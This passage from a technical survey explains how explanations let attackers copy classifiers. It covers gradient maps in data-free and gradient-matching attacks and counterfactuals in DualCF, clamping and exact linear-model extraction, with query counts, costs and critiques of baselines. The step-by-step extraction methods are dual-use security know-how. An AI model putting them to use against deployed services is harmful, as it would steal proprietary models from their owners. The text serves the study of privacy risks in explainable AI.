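The generator only has to produce images for which the surrogate and the model being copied still give different outputs, so the images don't need to look like anything recognizable. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to find new images for which the outputs differ.

The second step is the expensive one. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement $L$ changes with each pixel. If $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the outputs of target and surrogate, and $\ell$ measures the difference between them, the chain rule gives

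$$\nabla L(x) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}}\,\nabla \hat{f}(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The attacker can calculate everything here except $\nabla f(x)$, the target's own gradient. The standard attack, described on WPI's *Data-Free Model Extraction* page, approximates this gradient by changing the image slightly and querying again. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) takes it from the explanation, so the generator receives exactly the same update as if the attacker had the target's weights.

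In the CIFAR-10 test, the target was a ResNet-34 and the surrogate a smaller ResNet-18. The standard attack reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries, according to the figures that Oksuz and colleagues collect. With gradient explanations, the surrogate matched that after 2.5 million queries, an eightfold saving, and reached 91.61% after 20 million. But the baseline came from a weak rerun of the standard attack, whose inventors had reported 88.1% on CIFAR-10. Measured against that figure, the final advantage would fall from about ten points to less than four, and the saving in queries would also shrink.

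An eightfold reduction in queries is also modest for an explanation that contains 3,072 numbers per class. The standard attack uses crude estimates instead of measuring all of these numbers, so replacing the estimates with exact values saves far fewer queries than measuring each gradient in full would require.

Even 2.5 million queries is a lot. At one query a second, they would take 29 days, and 20 million would take more than seven months. The cost varies greatly between services. At Google's 2016 minimum of 50 cents per thousand queries, 2.5 million would cost $1,250, instead of $10,000 for 20 million. At the 25 cents per query that Quan and colleagues assume, the attack would cost $625,000 instead of $5 million, and collecting and labelling photographs would almost certainly be cheaper. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues consider the query cost of earlier data-free attacks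 prohibitive against online services that charge per query. According to WPI, the danger is greater for models that run on the user's own device, where queries are usually free and unlimited.

### What processing does to the gradient

In a follow-up under the same title, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested whether *MEGEX* still works when the service processes its gradients. They compared raw gradients with SmoothGrad and with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

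They found a way to recover gradients from the second method's output. The explanations of an image and of a very slightly brighter version differ only by the last small part of the path, so subtracting one from the other isolates the gradient at the end of the path. This doubles the number of queries for each gradient. Subtraction worked on networks of up to four layers but not on deep ones such as ResNet-18, where the regions in which the network is linear are so small that any practical change in brightness takes the image outside them.

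On CIFAR-10, only raw gradients worked well. After 20 million queries, the surrogate ended at about 40% accuracy with Integrated Gradients and between 40% and 60% with SmoothGrad. Judging by the 81% in the earlier rerun, an attacker would have done better to ignore these explanations and use the standard attack.

This appears to contradict Milli and colleagues, who found SmoothGrad as useful to an attacker as raw gradients, but the two attacks use gradients for different purposes. In gradient matching, the attacker already has informative images and uses the smoothed gradient as an additional training target, which can help even if it is slightly wrong. In the data-free attack, the gradient determines which images the attacker sends next. If its direction is wrong, the generator learns to produce images from which the surrogate learns little.

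The attacker's copy of the classifier reached about 60% accuracy when SmoothGrad used 25 noisy versions of each image, but about 40% with 10 versions or one, so the averaging itself did not provide the protection. With one version, the service returns the gradient at a randomly shifted image, and averaging over more versions cancels out much of that random error. Within SmoothGrad, at least, heavier averaging gave both cleaner maps and better copies, which counts against Miura and colleagues' suggestion that making explanations clearer for people may remove information useful to an attacker.

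Explanations clearly helped the data-free attack on only one of the three datasets, CIFAR-10, which weakens the general case that they help such attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the standard attack without explanations did about as well as the attack with raw gradients. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, every version succeeded after a million queries, including one whose generator received no training, and the standard attack was only slightly slower.

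### Training on predictions and explanations together

Anli Yan and co-authors have used explanations as a second subject for the surrogate to learn. In their DTMEA attack, the surrogate learns the target's predictions and its explanations jointly, with explanations from four feature-importance methods. Oksuz and colleagues give the largest improvements in accuracy over training on predictions alone:

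| Dataset | Largest gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.45 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Oksuz and colleagues regard this as a relatively clean test of what explanations add, because the design otherwise stays the same. An attacker with enough ordinary queries already copies a digit classifier well, so the gain in accuracy on MNIST could be small even if explanations of digits leak a lot. That gain also would not show a saving in queries like the hundredfold one Milli and colleagues found. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity at each number of queries, which an attacker who pays per query would want to know.

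*Explanation leaks* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack that combines image explanations with predictions. The gains were again largest on the two CIFAR datasets, and some of the advantage remained when the attacker had to compute the explanations without help.

*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the data-free setting. *MEGEX* needs something close to a true gradient to train its generator. The newer attack, DMEAE, instead adds an explanation term to the loss used to create the synthetic images, so it can work with Grad-CAM or LIME. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it produced more accurate surrogates than two data-free attacks that use only predictions.

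They also tested a simple defence in which the service perturbs its explanations before release. This changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Either the explanations kept most of their value to the attack after the perturbation, or they had contributed little to begin with. DMEAE's lead over the two rival attacks does not show which is true, because those attacks differ from it in more than the explanations. Running DMEAE without its explanation term would show how much the explanations contribute.

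The hundredfold, sixfold and eightfold savings above do not show which attack is best, because the attackers had different images and accuracy goals. Such comparisons are a problem across the field. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which examines attacks that train surrogates of image classifiers, finds no common standard for designing or evaluating them.

### Larger and newer models

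Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and their targets were small even by the standards of the time. Oksuz and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, name no image classifier larger than ResNet-34 or VGG11 among the targets of extraction attacks that use explanations. The photographs in CIFAR-10 measure 32 by 32 pixels. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested gradient matching on a modern vision transformer (a design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another), or used it to try to copy a classifier of full-size photographs completely.

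The nearest evidence comes from evasion attacks, which Quan and colleagues studied alongside extraction. In evasion, the attacker looks for a barely visible change to an image that makes the target misclassify it. Their target was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one version of the attack, they tuned a surrogate to match the target's prediction and explanation for the image, then used the surrogate to find the change. After 1,000 queries, this succeeded on 60% of images when the target returned SmoothGrad maps and on 53% when it returned raw gradients. A standard attack without explanations succeeded on 6.7%.

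Matching explanations can therefore work on a larger network and larger images, at least for a surrogate that only has to be accurate near one image. A complete copy needs to be accurate everywhere, and the savings that Milli and colleagues measured were already falling as the networks grew.

Quan and colleagues also tested maps without signs, which are closer to the pictures people usually see. A different evasion attack, guided by these maps, needed three to five times fewer queries when the service returned scores, and about half as many when it returned only labels. Signed gradients, used with a method suited to them, reduced queries about tenfold in both settings. A surrogate trained on unsigned maps would have to match the sizes of the target's gradients without information about their directions, and the extraction experiments don't show how much this would hinder the attacker.

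## How do counterfactual explanations help an attacker train a copy?

A list of gradients means little to someone who has been refused a loan, so a lender can give that person a counterfactual instead. An attacker can add the counterfactual directly to the surrogate's training data, because it has the same format as any other input and the attacker already knows its label.

### How a service computes a counterfactual

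To explain a decision about an input $x$, the service searches for the point $c$ that minimises

$$L(f(c),\,y) + |c - x|$$

Here $f$ is the target model and $y$ is the outcome the applicant wanted. The loss $L$ is large while $f$ still gives the unwanted answer at $c$, so it pushes the search across the decision boundary. The second term is the distance from the original input, which keeps the search from going much further than necessary.

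The refused applicant in the earlier loan model has income 1 and debt 2. If the service measures straight-line distance, the nearest approved point has income 1.4 and debt 1.8. If it adds up the absolute changes in income and debt, the nearest approved point has income 1.5 and the same debt. Both points have $z = 0$, so they lie exactly on the boundary.

Some tools return several counterfactuals, so that people can choose the change that suits them. One such tool is DiCE, which Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used for the first extraction attack of this kind. It chooses $k$ counterfactuals together by minimising

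$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(c_i),\,y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|c_i - x| - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

A larger $\lambda_1$ keeps the counterfactuals closer to the original, and a larger $\lambda_2$ makes them differ more from one another. One of the paper's examples is a 33-year-old professional whose predicted income is no more than $50,000. The first counterfactual gives her a doctorate, capital gains of $33,703 and a 39-hour week. The second gives her a white-collar job, capital gains of $99,985 and capital losses of $4,333. Neither is a small change in everyday terms, and whether a counterfactual is "nearby" depends on how the service measures distance.

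Points near the boundary are useful because most ordinary inputs lie far from it, where many different surrogates would label them correctly. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) quantify this for logistic models in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*. A training point's contribution to estimating the weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the same factor that appears in the loan model's gradient, so one point on the boundary contributes about as much as 25 points with a score of 0.99. This ratio is a rough guide for an attacker, because the theorem assumes that the two kinds of point are otherwise similarly spread and that chance decides each label, whereas a lender applies a fixed cut-off.

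### The first attack

Aïvodji and colleagues attacked small neural networks trained on three datasets of personal records. The Adult dataset contains US census data on 48,842 people, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. COMPAS covers 7,214 offenders in Florida, and the model predicts who will reoffend within two years. Default Credit covers 29,986 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the model predicts who will default.

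The attacker has a pool of records similar to the target's training data but not included in it. For each query, the service returns a label and one counterfactual, and the attacker trains the surrogate on the query and the counterfactual as if both were ordinary labelled records. A thousand queries therefore yield 2,000 training points, half from each class. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker could send them all in one batch.

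| Dataset | Fidelity after 250 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries | Fidelity from labels alone | Queries used for labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92% | 94–95% | 81% | 8,059 |
| COMPAS | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71% or 85% | 1,192 |
| Default Credit | 98% | 98–99% | 89% | 4,948 |

The results differed little between attackers who knew the target's architecture and attackers who tried five other architectures and kept the best. Whether the explanation method used the training data also made little difference. The ranges cover all of these cases.

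The attacker's knowledge of the population mattered more. On Adult, Aïvodji and colleagues tested an attacker who had no real records but knew how common each attribute value was, and made up people by drawing each attribute separately. Fidelity after 1,000 queries was still about 93%. An attacker who knew nothing about the population, and drew each attribute uniformly from its possible values, reached only 84% to 86%. This attacker had already reached 82% after 100 queries, so the additional queries hardly helped. Uniform sampling produces many implausible people, such as teenagers with doctorates, and their counterfactuals probably reveal parts of the boundary that are near few real people.

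In a further experiment, fidelity rose when the service returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query instead of one. In another, it tended to rise when the service set DiCE to give more weight to closeness and variety, which make the explanations useful to applicants.

### A weak opponent

The last two columns of the table make counterfactuals look very valuable. On Adult, an attacker with explanations did better with 250 queries than a label-only attacker did with 8,059. Even the attacker who sampled people uniformly did better than the label-only attacker, who had real records and eight times as many queries. Oksuz and colleagues repeat this comparison in their survey.

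But the label-only surrogates had probably learned to do little more than predict the more common class. Their accuracy was 76.06% on Adult and 77.86% on Default Credit. In the copies of these datasets used in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024), 75.9% of people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and 77.9% of the credit-card customers do not default. A model that always predicted the more common class would therefore have almost exactly the same accuracy as the label-only surrogates. That behavior would also explain why their results on each dataset are identical to two decimal places whichever architecture the attacker used.

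On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the fidelity of the surrogate trained only on labels rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker chose among other architectures. The queries were the same, so the labels must have contained information that the first surrogate had not learned.

Aïvodji and colleagues point out that a label-only training set can be imbalanced between classes, while counterfactuals balance it automatically. An attacker can also balance the classes without explanations, for instance by giving the rarer class more weight in training. Their experiment shows that an attacker with counterfactuals can make a good copy from a few hundred queries, but it doesn't measure how much more the counterfactuals reveal than labels alone.

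### Why the copied boundary lands in the wrong place

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary records also harms the copy. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call the problem decision boundary shift.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example uses income as its only feature. The attacker has a refused point at £30,000 and an approved point, the counterfactual, at £45,000. Training rewards a surrogate for separating the two classes confidently, so its boundary tends to settle near the middle of the gap, at about £37,500. The bank's boundary is at £45,000, so the surrogate approves everyone who earns between those two amounts, although the bank would refuse them.

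Adding approved customers who earn £80,000 would not help much, because they are further from the boundary than the counterfactual. Adding a refused applicant who earns £43,000 would help a lot, because it would move the middle of the gap up to £44,000. More queries therefore reduce the error, but mainly when one happens to fall near the boundary. With many features, a few random queries also misplace different parts of the surrogate's boundary on each attempt, so the quality of the copy varies.

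The shift is worse with one-sided counterfactuals because they all lie on the approved side and shift the boundary in the same direction. If the bank also explained its approvals, it would tell the customer earning £80,000 that an income just below £45,000 would have led to a refusal. The attacker would then have a refused point and an approved point very close together, and the right place for the boundary is midway between them.

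### The counterfactual of a counterfactual

DualCF obtains such pairs deliberately:

1. The attacker sends an input and receives its counterfactual.
2. The attacker sends that counterfactual back as a new query and receives a second counterfactual, which lies just on the original side of the boundary.
3. After collecting enough pairs, the attacker trains the surrogate on them and leaves out the original inputs.

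The same method produced both members of a pair, so they lie at similar distances from the target's decision boundary. If the target is linear, a single pair is enough to recover the boundary exactly. Neural networks learn from small batches, and Wang and colleagues keep each pair together in one batch. When they split the pairs across batches, the surrogate agreed with the target less often. A variant called DualCFX, which also trains on the original inputs, did slightly better than training on the pairs alone.

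Wang and colleagues tested the methods on two artificial datasets and three real ones, covering personal credit, home-equity loans and Boston house prices, and repeated each test 100 times. With few queries, DualCF and DualCFX had the highest fidelity on all five datasets, and their results generally varied less between runs. Raising the required counterfactual score from 0.6 to 0.9 made little difference. An overconfident network's scores climb steeply near the boundary, so a point scoring 0.9 can still lie close to it.

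DualCF sends two requests for every starting input, which matters to an attacker who pays per request. It also needs a service that explains favourable decisions. A lender that explains only refusals would give no counterfactual in the second step, because the first counterfactual is an approved applicant.

### Changing the loss instead of the queries

Dissanayake and Dutta designed Counterfactual Clamping for a service that explains only refusals. It leaves the queries alone and changes how the surrogate learns from the answers:

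1. The attacker sends an input and records its label, 0 for a refusal or 1 for an approval.
2. If the label is 0, the attacker also requests a counterfactual and gives it the special label 0.5.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate with a loss that treats the two kinds of point differently.

For an ordinary input, the loss is the usual cross-entropy $L$ between the surrogate's score and the label. For a counterfactual $c$, it is

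$$\begin{cases} L(\hat{f}(c),\,k) - h(k) & \text{if } \hat{f}(c) \le k \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{f}(c) > k\end{cases}$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the surrogate, $k$ is usually 0.5, and $h(k)$ is a constant that makes the loss zero when the score is exactly $k$.

Suppose the surrogate gives the £45,000 counterfactual a score of 0.2. The clamping loss is 0.22, so training raises the score until it reaches 0.5, where the loss is zero and the counterfactual has no further influence. Under ordinary training, the loss at 0.5 would still be 0.69, and training could reduce it by moving the surrogate's boundary further below £45,000. With clamping, the refused applicant on £30,000 still pushes the boundary up, and the counterfactual pushes it back down only if it rises above £45,000. The boundary therefore settles close to £45,000.

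Requiring a score of exactly 0.5 for every counterfactual is simpler, but it worked less well when Dissanayake and Dutta tried it. In practice, counterfactuals often lie some way inside the approving side, so forcing their scores down to 0.5 shifts the copy's boundary into that side.

In the main experiment, the attacker made 400 queries to a network with two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units. Dissanayake and Dutta compared clamping with ordinary training, which is the method Aïvodji and colleagues used, and gave the attacker one-sided counterfactuals in both cases. The HELOC dataset contains records of home-equity loan applicants. The figures are fidelity on held-out real records, averaged over 100 repetitions, with the spread between repetitions after the ± sign.

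| Dataset | Ordinary training, architecture known | Clamping, architecture known | Ordinary training, architecture unknown | Clamping, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91 ± 3.2% | 94 ± 3.2% | 91 ± 4.5% | 94 ± 3.2% |
| COMPAS | 92 ± 3.2% | 96 ± 2.0% | 91 ± 8.9% | 96 ± 3.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 89 ± 8.9% | 99 ± 0.9% | 90 ± 7.7% | 97 ± 4.5% |
| HELOC | 91 ± 4.7% | 96 ± 2.2% | 90 ± 7.4% | 95 ± 5.5% |

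Clamping has the higher average in every row, and an average over 100 repetitions varies much less than a single run, so the improvement is probably real. But an attacker makes only one copy, and on Adult the three-point gain is no larger than the spread between runs. The most convincing result is for credit cards, where clamping cut the average disagreement from 11% to 1% and made the outcome far more predictable when the attacker knew the architecture.

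Setting $k = 1$ reduces the clamping loss to the ordinary training loss, so the two attackers differ only in their value of $k$. This makes the experiment a clean test of how best to use one-sided counterfactuals, but it can't show how much the counterfactuals themselves helped, because it includes no attacker that sees only labels.

A second comparison included a service that explains both kinds of decision. On HELOC, with 200 starting inputs and a known architecture, ordinary training on counterfactuals from both sides reached 96%, while clamping on one-sided counterfactuals reached 92%. Clamping therefore did not fully make up for the information missing when a lender explains only refusals. Clamping matched or beat DualCFX in every test when it used all the data that DualCFX collects.

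These figures count starting inputs rather than requests, which favors DualCFX because it makes two requests per input. For an attacker who pays per request, the relevant comparison is between DualCFX with 100 inputs and ordinary training with 200. On the credit-card data, DualCFX is still two or three points ahead. On HELOC, its lead falls to one point if the attacker knows the architecture, and it trails by four points if not.

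### A retest with much lower fidelity

In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) wanted a method for auditors, who may have a small, fixed set of decisions and cannot send more queries. They also object to assuming that counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, because constraints such as features that a person cannot change often push counterfactuals well past it.

Their method treats counterfactuals as partly typical of both classes. It represents the refused applicants by a cloud of 50 points that lies between the real refused applicants and the counterfactuals, and it represents the approved applicants in the same way. Each cloud is a Wasserstein barycentre, which means it minimises a weighted measure of how far its points must move to match the two groups it lies between. The surrogate gives a new applicant the label of the nearer cloud.

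With 100 records from each class and 100 one-sided counterfactuals, Zhao and colleagues reran the two earlier methods against neural networks and obtained these fidelities:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 42% | 77% | 86% |
| HELOC | 43% | 64% | 70% |
| California housing | 46% | 72% | 71% |

Dissanayake and Dutta had reported more than 90% on COMPAS for both earlier methods against a network of the same size, using half as many records. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to preprocessing, which rescales numbers and encodes categories before they reach the model. Earlier experiments generally let the attacker use the target's preprocessing, but a real service would probably keep it secret.

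Preprocessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Random guessing would give a fidelity of about 50%, so a surrogate at 42% has learned something badly wrong, and a competent attacker would notice and retrain it. The retest is good evidence that fidelities above 90% depend on favourable conditions, but weaker evidence that RECAST is better than a well-tuned version of the older attacks.

The workshop paper that preceded it, *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), does not resolve the discrepancy. It reports around 90% for ordinary training, but its averages and spreads for 500 queries are the same as those Dissanayake and Dutta published for 400.

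*On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who knew less, sending random numbers as queries without knowing the architecture. The target had 16 hidden layers, and a second neural network generated its counterfactuals. After 1,000 queries, fidelity was 80% on California housing and 96% on brain recordings labelled by whether the person's eyes were open. Not knowing the population therefore reduced fidelity much more on the housing data. This experiment also has no label-only attacker for comparison.

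### What counterfactuals add to labels

The tests by Wang and colleagues give a fairer comparison than tests of the first attack, because their main experiments used classes of roughly equal size. Attackers with counterfactuals still did better than attackers with labels alone when queries were few. With more queries, the gap between all the methods narrowed, because an attacker with enough labels can train a good surrogate without counterfactuals.

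In *RECAST*, Zhao and colleagues ran their method with and without counterfactuals. On a balanced version of Adult, with 100 records per class, fidelity was 90.8% with counterfactuals and 81.6% without, so they added about nine percentage points for this method and this amount of data. The 81.6% also confirms that the original label-only baseline was weak. That baseline needed 8,059 queries to reach 81% on a version of Adult where giving everyone the same answer works well, while *RECAST* reached a similar figure with 200 labels on a version where that doesn't work well.

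In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a decision tree trained only on labels caught up with RECAST at around 1,000 records per class. This may be partly because RECAST's surrogate can only produce a flat boundary. It measures the distance from an applicant to a cloud as the root-mean-square distance to the cloud's points, and comparing two such distances always gives a flat boundary. Such a surrogate needs little data, but it can't follow a curved boundary however much data it gets. A more flexible surrogate might have kept the benefit of the counterfactuals for longer.

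Hamman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used counterfactuals cooperatively, to train small language models to imitate larger ones on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and replaced half of the original examples with counterfactuals of the other half, such as "I hated the movie" for "I loved the movie". The gains were largest with 64 examples or fewer. With eight examples, one version of the method improved results on film reviews by more than ten points, but that version also uses the larger model's internal activations, which an outside attacker would not have. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the approach from classification to answering questions about a given text.

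Attackers can also produce their own counterfactuals more easily when the inputs are text. In a small test on a classifier of toxic comments, Zhao and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite each toxic comment with as few changes as possible, and kept the rewrites that the classifier accepted as non-toxic. With 100 to 200 comments per class, the surrogate's fidelity levelled off at around 80%. An attacker could do the same against a service that returns only labels, using one extra query for each rewrite.

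## How many counterfactuals does an exact copy take?

Training a surrogate on counterfactuals can bring it close to its target but doesn't guarantee an exact copy. For some kinds of model, an attacker can calculate the decision boundary from the counterfactuals, and researchers have proved how many are needed. The proofs assume that the service is an oracle that always returns an ideal answer, such as the closest counterfactual that exists. Ordinary explanation software often doesn't, so the proofs matter in practice only where this assumption is realistic.

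### One answer for a linear model

The applicant the loan model refused has income 1 and debt 2. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is (1.4, 1.8), a step of (0.4, −0.2), which is one fifth of the model's weights, (2, −1). In a linear model, this step is always parallel to the weights, because the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, and the weights are also at right angles to the boundary.

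The attacker can therefore use the step as the surrogate's weights. At the counterfactual, $0.4 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 1.8 = 0.2$, so the boundary must be

$$0.4 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} = 0.2$$

Multiplying by five gives the lender's boundary, $2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} = 1$. The refusal shows which side of the boundary is refused, so the surrogate gives every possible applicant the same label as the target.

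The surrogate's scores are still wrong, but the attacker can correct them with one score from the service. The applicant's score of 0.27 corresponds to $z = -1$, while the attacker's formula gives $0.4 - 0.4 - 0.2 = -0.2$, so the attacker multiplies the whole formula by five.

The same calculation works for any number of features. A linear boundary in $p$ features has $p$ unknowns, apart from its overall scale, and a counterfactual contains $p$ numbers.

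Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual is enough for every differentiable distance, meaning one without corners. To see why, imagine a circle growing around the applicant until it touches the boundary. The point of contact is the counterfactual, and only one straight line can touch a circle at a given point without cutting into it. If $D(s)$ is the length of a step $s$, $x$ the query and $c$ its counterfactual, the attacker calculates

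$$\hat{a} = \nabla D(c - x), \qquad \hat{b} = \hat{a} \cdot c$$

and the boundary is the set of inputs whose weighted sum, with weights $\hat{a}$, equals $\hat{b}$.

The attacker must know which distance the service uses. Suppose the lender counts each unit of debt as two when measuring distance. The closest counterfactual is then about (1.47, 1.94), a step of (8/17, −1/17). An attacker who assumed plain distance would conclude that income matters eight times as much as debt. Using the $D$ that matches the lender's rule gives the correct ratio of 2 to −1.

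### Distances with corners

If the lender measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, the points at a given distance from the applicant form a diamond instead of a circle. As the distance grows, the diamond first touches the boundary at a corner, (1.5, 2), and many lines can pass through a corner without cutting into the diamond. The attacker learns one point on the boundary, that a higher income helps, and that the weight on debt is no larger in size than the weight on income. The same counterfactual could have come from a model in which more debt improves an applicant's score.

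This still settles some decisions. Every boundary consistent with the answer puts an applicant with income 3 and debt 1 on the approved side, but some put an applicant with income 2 and debt 1 on the refused side. Otto and colleagues give an efficient test for whether an attacker can already be certain of a decision. It works for any collection of labels and counterfactuals, so someone who has collected a few explanations and cannot send queries can also use it.

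A second counterfactual completes the copy. An applicant with no income and no debt would receive the counterfactual (0.5, 0), and only one line passes through both (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 2). With $p$ features, the attacker needs $p$ boundary points that do not all lie on a flat surface of lower dimension than the boundary. Otto and colleagues use one query to find the direction in which the counterfactuals move, then choose $p$ more starting points that are certain to produce suitable boundary points. This takes $p + 1$ queries, or at most $2p - 1$ if the first few starting points lie on the boundary.

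Their theorem shows that $p + 1$ queries are enough for an exact copy. An attacker can't generally do much better, because once the direction is known, each further counterfactual supplies only one equation, and there are $p$ unknowns.

The same bound holds if the lender measures distance by the largest single change. The applicant's counterfactual is then about (1.33, 1.67), with income up and debt down by a third of a unit each. It reveals the signs of both weights but not which is larger.

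An attacker who sees only labels can also find boundary points, by repeatedly halving the gap between a refused applicant and an approved one. About 20 labels locate a point to within a millionth of the original gap, so a complete copy of a model with 20 features takes roughly 400 labels. With counterfactuals, it takes 21 queries if the distance has corners and one if it does not. Otto and colleagues recommend that owners of linear models choose a distance with corners. This removes most of the attacker's advantage, but counterfactuals still reduce the number of queries about twentyfold compared with labels alone.

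### Counterfactuals past the boundary

An applicant who follows a counterfactual exactly ends up on the boundary, where a small change in circumstances could bring another refusal. A robust counterfactual leaves a margin, so that every point within a chosen distance $\rho$ of it also gets the new decision. With straight-line distance and $\rho = 0.1$, the loan applicant would be told to aim for about (1.49, 1.76).

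The margin hardly hinders an attacker who knows it. The step from the input to the counterfactual still points along the weights, and moving back by the margin of 0.1 leads to the boundary. Otto and colleagues prove that one robust counterfactual and one label are enough to copy the model exactly when the distance is differentiable, and that $p + 1$ of each are enough when the distance has corners.

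They describe this as doubling the number of queries and adding a layer of privacy, but the number doubles only if the label and the explanation count as separate queries. Many services return both together, and a lender that explains only refusals reveals the label by sending an explanation. In either case, the attacker needs no extra queries.

The DualCF attack requests the counterfactual of a counterfactual to deal with a margin the attacker does not know. In the loan model, the second counterfactual would be about (1.31, 1.84), as far inside the refusing side as the first is inside the approving side. The boundary lies halfway between them and perpendicular to the line that joins them, so Wang and colleagues need only one pair to copy a linear model exactly. This method requires equal margins on both sides. If the margins differ, or if the service explains only refusals, an attacker could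 use about 20 labels to find where the boundary crosses the line between the applicant and the first counterfactual.

### Refusals only, and features with limits

Dissanayake and Dutta calculate how much harder the attack becomes when a service explains only its refusals. They assume that the attacker picks applicants at random from the whole range of possible inputs. If the model refuses a share $v$ of that range, the chance of copying a linear model exactly with $n$ queries is

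$$1 - (1-v)^n$$

because a single refusal is enough, and the attacker fails only if the model approves all $n$ applicants. If it refuses 30% of the range, ten queries succeed with a probability of $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. If it refuses only 1%, ten queries succeed less than 10% of the time, and reaching 97% takes about 350.

However, an attacker has little reason to choose applicants at random. An applicant with no income and large debts would almost certainly be refused on the first attempt, and the refusal would come with a counterfactual. Explaining only refusals therefore offers very little protection for linear models.

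The attack is harder with real features, because the proof by Otto and colleagues assumes that every feature can take any value, and many real features can't. For an applicant with no income and no debt, the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance would be (0.4, −0.2). Debt can't be negative, so a sensible service would return (0.5, 0) instead. An attacker who relied on the step from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) would wrongly conclude that the model ignores debt. Starting from an applicant with moderate values for both features avoids this mistake, but Otto and colleagues leave open the cases where features are categories, yes-or-no answers or impossible to change.

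They also assume that the service finds the exact optimum. A service could easily do this for a linear model with unrestricted numerical features, because a short formula gives the closest point. But many services use general-purpose search programs that stop at a reasonably good answer. If the counterfactual is slightly off, the recovered weights are too, and the copy is no longer exact.

### Curved boundaries

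The growing circle works just as well if the boundary is a smooth curve. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the step to the closest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. Each answer therefore gives the attacker a tangent, the flat surface that touches the boundary at the counterfactual and runs in the same direction there.

Suppose a target model with two features approves everyone inside a circle. Four evenly spaced counterfactuals give four tangents, which enclose the circle in a square. A surrogate that approves everyone inside the square never refuses anyone the target would approve, but its approved region is 27% too large. Eight tangents reduce the excess to 5.5%, and sixteen to 1.3%. Doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the excess to about a quarter, but no finite number brings it to zero.

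With more features, tangents form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and progress becomes much slower. For $n$ random queries and $d$ features, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the average share of inputs on which the two models disagree shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

as $n$ becomes large. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of queries by $2^{(d-1)/2}$. With 11 features, this is a factor of 32. With 21 features it is 1,024, and with 41 it is about a million.

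The theorem requires a smooth boundary, a service that returns the exact closest point, and an approved region that is convex, meaning a straight line between two approved points never leaves it. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that few models satisfy the last condition. The tangents also help when the refused region is convex instead, but the attacker then generally needs many more queries to spread them evenly over the boundary. If neither region is convex, the attacker cannot tell from the tangents alone how to assemble a surrogate.

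The slow rate does not limit every attacker. The polytope method needs so many queries because it assumes almost nothing about the boundary's shape. Dissanayake and Dutta tested the theorem on spherical boundaries, where the error fell faster than predicted. An attacker who guessed that the boundary was a sphere could copy it exactly from two counterfactuals, because the lines from two queries through their counterfactuals meet at the sphere's centre.

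### Networks with flat pieces

A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces, and one closest counterfactual on a piece is enough to determine that piece's direction and position. An exact copy is therefore possible in principle.

To estimate how many queries it takes to find all the pieces, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into a grid of small cells. They assume that the boundary is flat inside each cell it crosses, so the attacker needs one counterfactual in every such cell. Let $k$ be the number of these cells. Some are easier to reach than others, so let $v^*$ be the share of possible queries whose counterfactual falls in the cell that is hardest to reach. After $n$ random queries, the chance of success is at least

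$$1 - k(1 - v^*)^n$$

The chance that all $n$ queries miss the hardest cell is $(1-v^*)^n$. No other cell is more likely to be missed, so multiplying by $k$ gives an upper limit on the chance of missing any cell. If there are 100 cells and one query in a thousand reaches the hardest one, about 7,600 queries give at least a 95% chance of success.

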